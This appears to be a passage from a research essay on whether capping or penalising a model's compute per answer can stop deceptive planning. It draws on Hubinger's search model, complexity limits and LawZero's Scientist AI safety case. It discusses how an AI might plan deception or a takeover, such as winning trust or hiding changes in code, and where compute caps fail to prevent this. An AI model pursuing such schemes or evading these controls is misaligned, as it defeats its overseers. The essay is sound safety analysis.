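A cap is also much less selective than a speed prior, because it excludes programs that exceed the limit but doesn't favour the faster of two programs within it. If a task needs only 20 of a network's 100 layers, the other 80 run anyway, and the network can use them for something else without extra compute. A cap could therefore leave too little compute for deception only on tasks that need nearly the whole budget, and the trained models measured on star graphs used far less than their full budget.

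### Searching during training

Hubinger and colleagues also have a simple model of where the search happens. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible policies. Performing well in a given environment takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the network's own search.

Let P be the number of bits that training supplies, and N the number of different situations, each of which needs its own policy. When the network runs, its own search supplies x bits in whatever situation it faces. Building a network that can search this well uses up f(x) of training's bits. The total for each situation is then

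(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose it takes 1,000 bits of training to build a search that improves the network's answer by 1 bit in every situation. If there are 100 situations, training could use those 1,000 bits to improve the stored policy for each situation by 10 bits, so storing policies is better. If there are 10,000 situations, each stored policy would improve by only 0.1 bits, so building a network that searches is better.

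In this model, a compute bound sets a maximum for x but does not change P, so the network will probably store more policies and search less. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to have the same effect, because it would push training to work out useful rules of thumb in advance. A rule learned in one situation often helps in another. The model assumes that the situations have nothing in common, so it understates the advantage of storing policies.

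In 2019, when the best chess programs all ran an explicit search, Hubinger and colleagues gave chess as an example of a game where this approach seemed to fail. They thought a plain network could plausibly play well only by learning something like a tree search of its own. Five years later, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish, a conventional chess program that searches, would rate each move. They used about 15 billion of Stockfish's ratings, which took about 24 years of computing time at 50 milliseconds each. The trained network uses one forward pass to rate each legal move, then plays the move with the highest rating. Against people on the website Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

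The 2019 prediction was partly right, since Leela Chess Zero's network looks several moves ahead within one forward pass. But it follows only one or two lines for a few moves, which is far less search than was used to generate its training data.

Route planning is a more exact example of this division of labour. For a map with 1,024 junctions, a table can give the next junction to drive to for every pair of current position and destination. It has about a million entries of 10 bits each, or 1.3 megabytes. Once a search has filled in the table, each move takes one lookup. A network with this table in its weights could reach any destination on the map without comparing routes. It would also look goal-directed to an observer, because it would recover from a wrong turn by looking up the next move from wherever it ended up.

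The stored result can come from a computation that is too serial for the network itself to run. Exact planning with chance events is P-complete, but the resulting policy is just a list with one action per state. Training can take any number of steps to produce that list, and the network then needs only a few layers to read from it.

Researchers call this approach amortised inference when the stored skill is estimating probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates it with wet grass. Estimating how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining is easy. Estimating how likely rain is if the grass is wet is harder, because it requires adding up all the other explanations, such as melting snow or a sprinkler. With 30 unstated yes-or-no circumstances, there are about a billion combinations. A network can instead be trained on many simulated cases until it can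 estimate the probability directly from the evidence. Most of the computation then happens once, in training, and answering each later question takes little computation.

### What the weights cannot hold

No network can store an answer for every possible input. A table of yes-or-no answers for every 40-bit input has about 10¹² entries, and each extra bit of input doubles its size. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights could not hold the table for 44-bit inputs, and a single token can carry 17 bits. For questions longer than two or three tokens, the weights have to contain something more compact than a list of answers.

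A network might have a cleverer kind of store. Complexity theorists use the term "advice" for precomputed help in the form of a polynomial-length string that may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. The weights of a trained network are advice by this definition. The definition doesn't limit the computation used to find the advice, so it covers even a training run of unlimited length.

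In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that polynomial-time algorithms with advice cannot solve every problem in NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy sorts questions into levels. Questions in NP, at the first level, have the form "is there a y that works?" The second level includes questions of the form "is there a y that works for every z?", such as whether a chess player has a move that is good against every reply. Higher levels alternate "there is" and "for every" more times. If the hierarchy collapsed in this way, questions at any level would be no harder than those at the second, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

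The proof starts from a question of the form "for every x, is there a y that fits it?" If a small circuit could tell whether a solution exists, a slightly larger one could find the solution by fixing one bit of y at a time and checking that the rest can still be completed. The original question is then equivalent to "is there a small circuit that outputs a fitting y for every x?" Swapping the order of "for every" and "there is" in this way puts phrases of the same kind next to each other in any longer question, so they can be merged until only two are left.

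If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, no amount of training can produce networks of polynomial size that solve every case of satisfiability, even with a chain of thought of polynomial length. A single forward pass has a similar limit. Training could fit a solution to a P-complete problem into one pass at every input length only if TC0 circuits could solve every problem in P. Theorists also doubt this, even when each input length can have its own circuit.

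Stored plans also go out of date. If a road closes on the map with 1,024 junctions, some entries in the table lead to a dead end. If the map has 3,000 roads, storing a separate table for each possible closure would take about 4 gigabytes, and storing one for each pair of closures would take about 6 terabytes. A network that searches would need only the map and a list of the closed roads. The advantage Hubinger and colleagues see in search is that it can produce a suitable plan at once in a situation that training never covered.

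### Good answers in common cases

The Karp–Lipton theorem is about exact answers to every input. A network that pursues a goal needs only plans that are good enough in the situations it meets. There are more than 10⁴⁰ legal chess positions, and DeepMind's network can't have stored them in 270 million weights. It must have learned general patterns that usually point to a good move, which is enough to beat nearly everyone. Complexity theory does not rule out a network that plans as well in business or politics as this one does in chess.

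For some problems, though, typical inputs are as hard as the worst ones. One of them is the five-cup shuffle when the task is to report the final row. Take any list of shuffles and disguise it as follows:

1. Between each pair of neighbouring shuffles, insert a random shuffle followed by its reversal. These cancel, so the final row stays the same.
2. Add one more random shuffle at the end, and remember it.
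3. Merge every original shuffle with the random ones next to it.

Each merged shuffle is now equally likely to be any of the 120 possible shuffles, independently of the others, so the disguised list looks random. Undoing the last random shuffle turns the disguised list's final row into the answer for the original list. A network that is right on 99 per cent of random lists could therefore solve any particular list with 99 per cent probability, and a vote over several disguised versions would make mistakes rare. The disguising and voting add only a few layers. So if shallow circuits can't solve the shuffle problem exactly, no training can make a one-pass transformer right on 99 per cent of random lists at every length.

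Cryptography also needs problems that are hard in nearly every case, since an encryption scheme is useless if an attacker can usually guess the key. A plan that depends on breaking a sound scheme whose key is fresh and random can't come from stored experience. But few plans are like this. Tasks such as winning someone's trust or hiding a change in a large program resemble things that have happened many times, and rules of thumb work well for them.

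### The Scientist AI

If training can do the searching, it matters what training searches for. This is relevant to the Scientist AI, a predictor meant to have no goals. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build it. In their overview of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three parts: the ability to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. They want to restrict the first two and keep increasing the third.

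The predictor takes a statement and some context, and outputs the probability that the statement is true. Its training data separates established facts from things people have said, so it can learn that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth without treating the claim as true. Training compares the predictions with a fixed set of data and never takes into account what happened after the system gave an answer, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who wants to forecast the World Cup correctly, and can do so by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly for Brazil. A predictor would have the same incentive if training rewarded it for how events turned out.

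Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, derive an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. These figures are illustrative, because the paper gives no measured value for R or C. It argues that R is tiny and assumes that C is not too large.

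In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio used the game of Go to explain why R should be tiny. If only one move in 100 is good and a win takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. In the same way, a random predictor would almost never make the many coordinated errors that a harmful scheme requires.

Networks that choose a Go move in one pass can play well, because their training rewarded winning and so found networks that random choice would not. In the same way, training could find dangerous predictors if it selects for them, however rare they are. The safety case therefore depends mainly on C being small. Consequence invariance is a good reason to expect this, since it removes the direct reward for steering events. But as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, it can't rule out an accidental link between dangerous predictors and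 something else that training favours.

Bengio and colleagues treat a shortage of compute as a source of error rather than a safeguard, and their guarantee does not cover harm from honest mistakes that result from it. They also add a component that generates chains of explanation before the system answers, which increases the computation used for each answer. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they also expect more compute to make the system more trustworthy.

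One passage in that 2025 paper resembles the speed prior. The paper argues that an inference network is always short of compute, so planning a takeover would make its predictions worse elsewhere, and training would penalize that. This argument relies on compute being scarce during training and involves no cap on the compute used to answer. It also fits awkwardly with the rest of the proposal, because more compute would weaken this pressure but is supposed to make the system safer. The paper also forbids any memory between queries, which makes it harder for a plan to continue from one answer to the next.

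The 2026 safety case doesn't depend on the second premise. It classes a predictor as dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the risk of a specified harm by too much, regardless of whether those answers came from a search, a stored habit or an ordinary error.

### Plans that still need a search

The second premise holds only if the search hasn't already been done. Training may have done it, as in chess, if it rewarded the outcome that the plan achieves. People may also have done it, since language models learn from text full of schemes that people have already worked out, and a model can reuse one without inventing it. Limiting the computation in each answer does little to rule out plans like these.

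A goal that training never rewarded is different, because training has not already searched for ways to achieve it. If the situation is also new, the network has to assemble the plan while answering, but it may not need much search to do so. Training can teach skills such as persuading people and finding flaws in software for harmless reasons. If the network already has those skills, it may only have to choose among a few dozen combinations of them, which it can do in one forward pass. In that case the second premise holds but the third does not.

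The first three premises all hold for a narrower group of plans. These plans serve a goal that training never rewarded, in circumstances unlike the training data. They have many steps, each choice depends on how the earlier ones turn out, and there is no rule of thumb for recognizing a promising plan when it is half finished. Outwitting defenders who keep changing their methods might be an example. But such a plan would normally take days and many separate answers, so whether the cap stops it depends on the fourth premise and on how much information the system can carry from one answer to the next.
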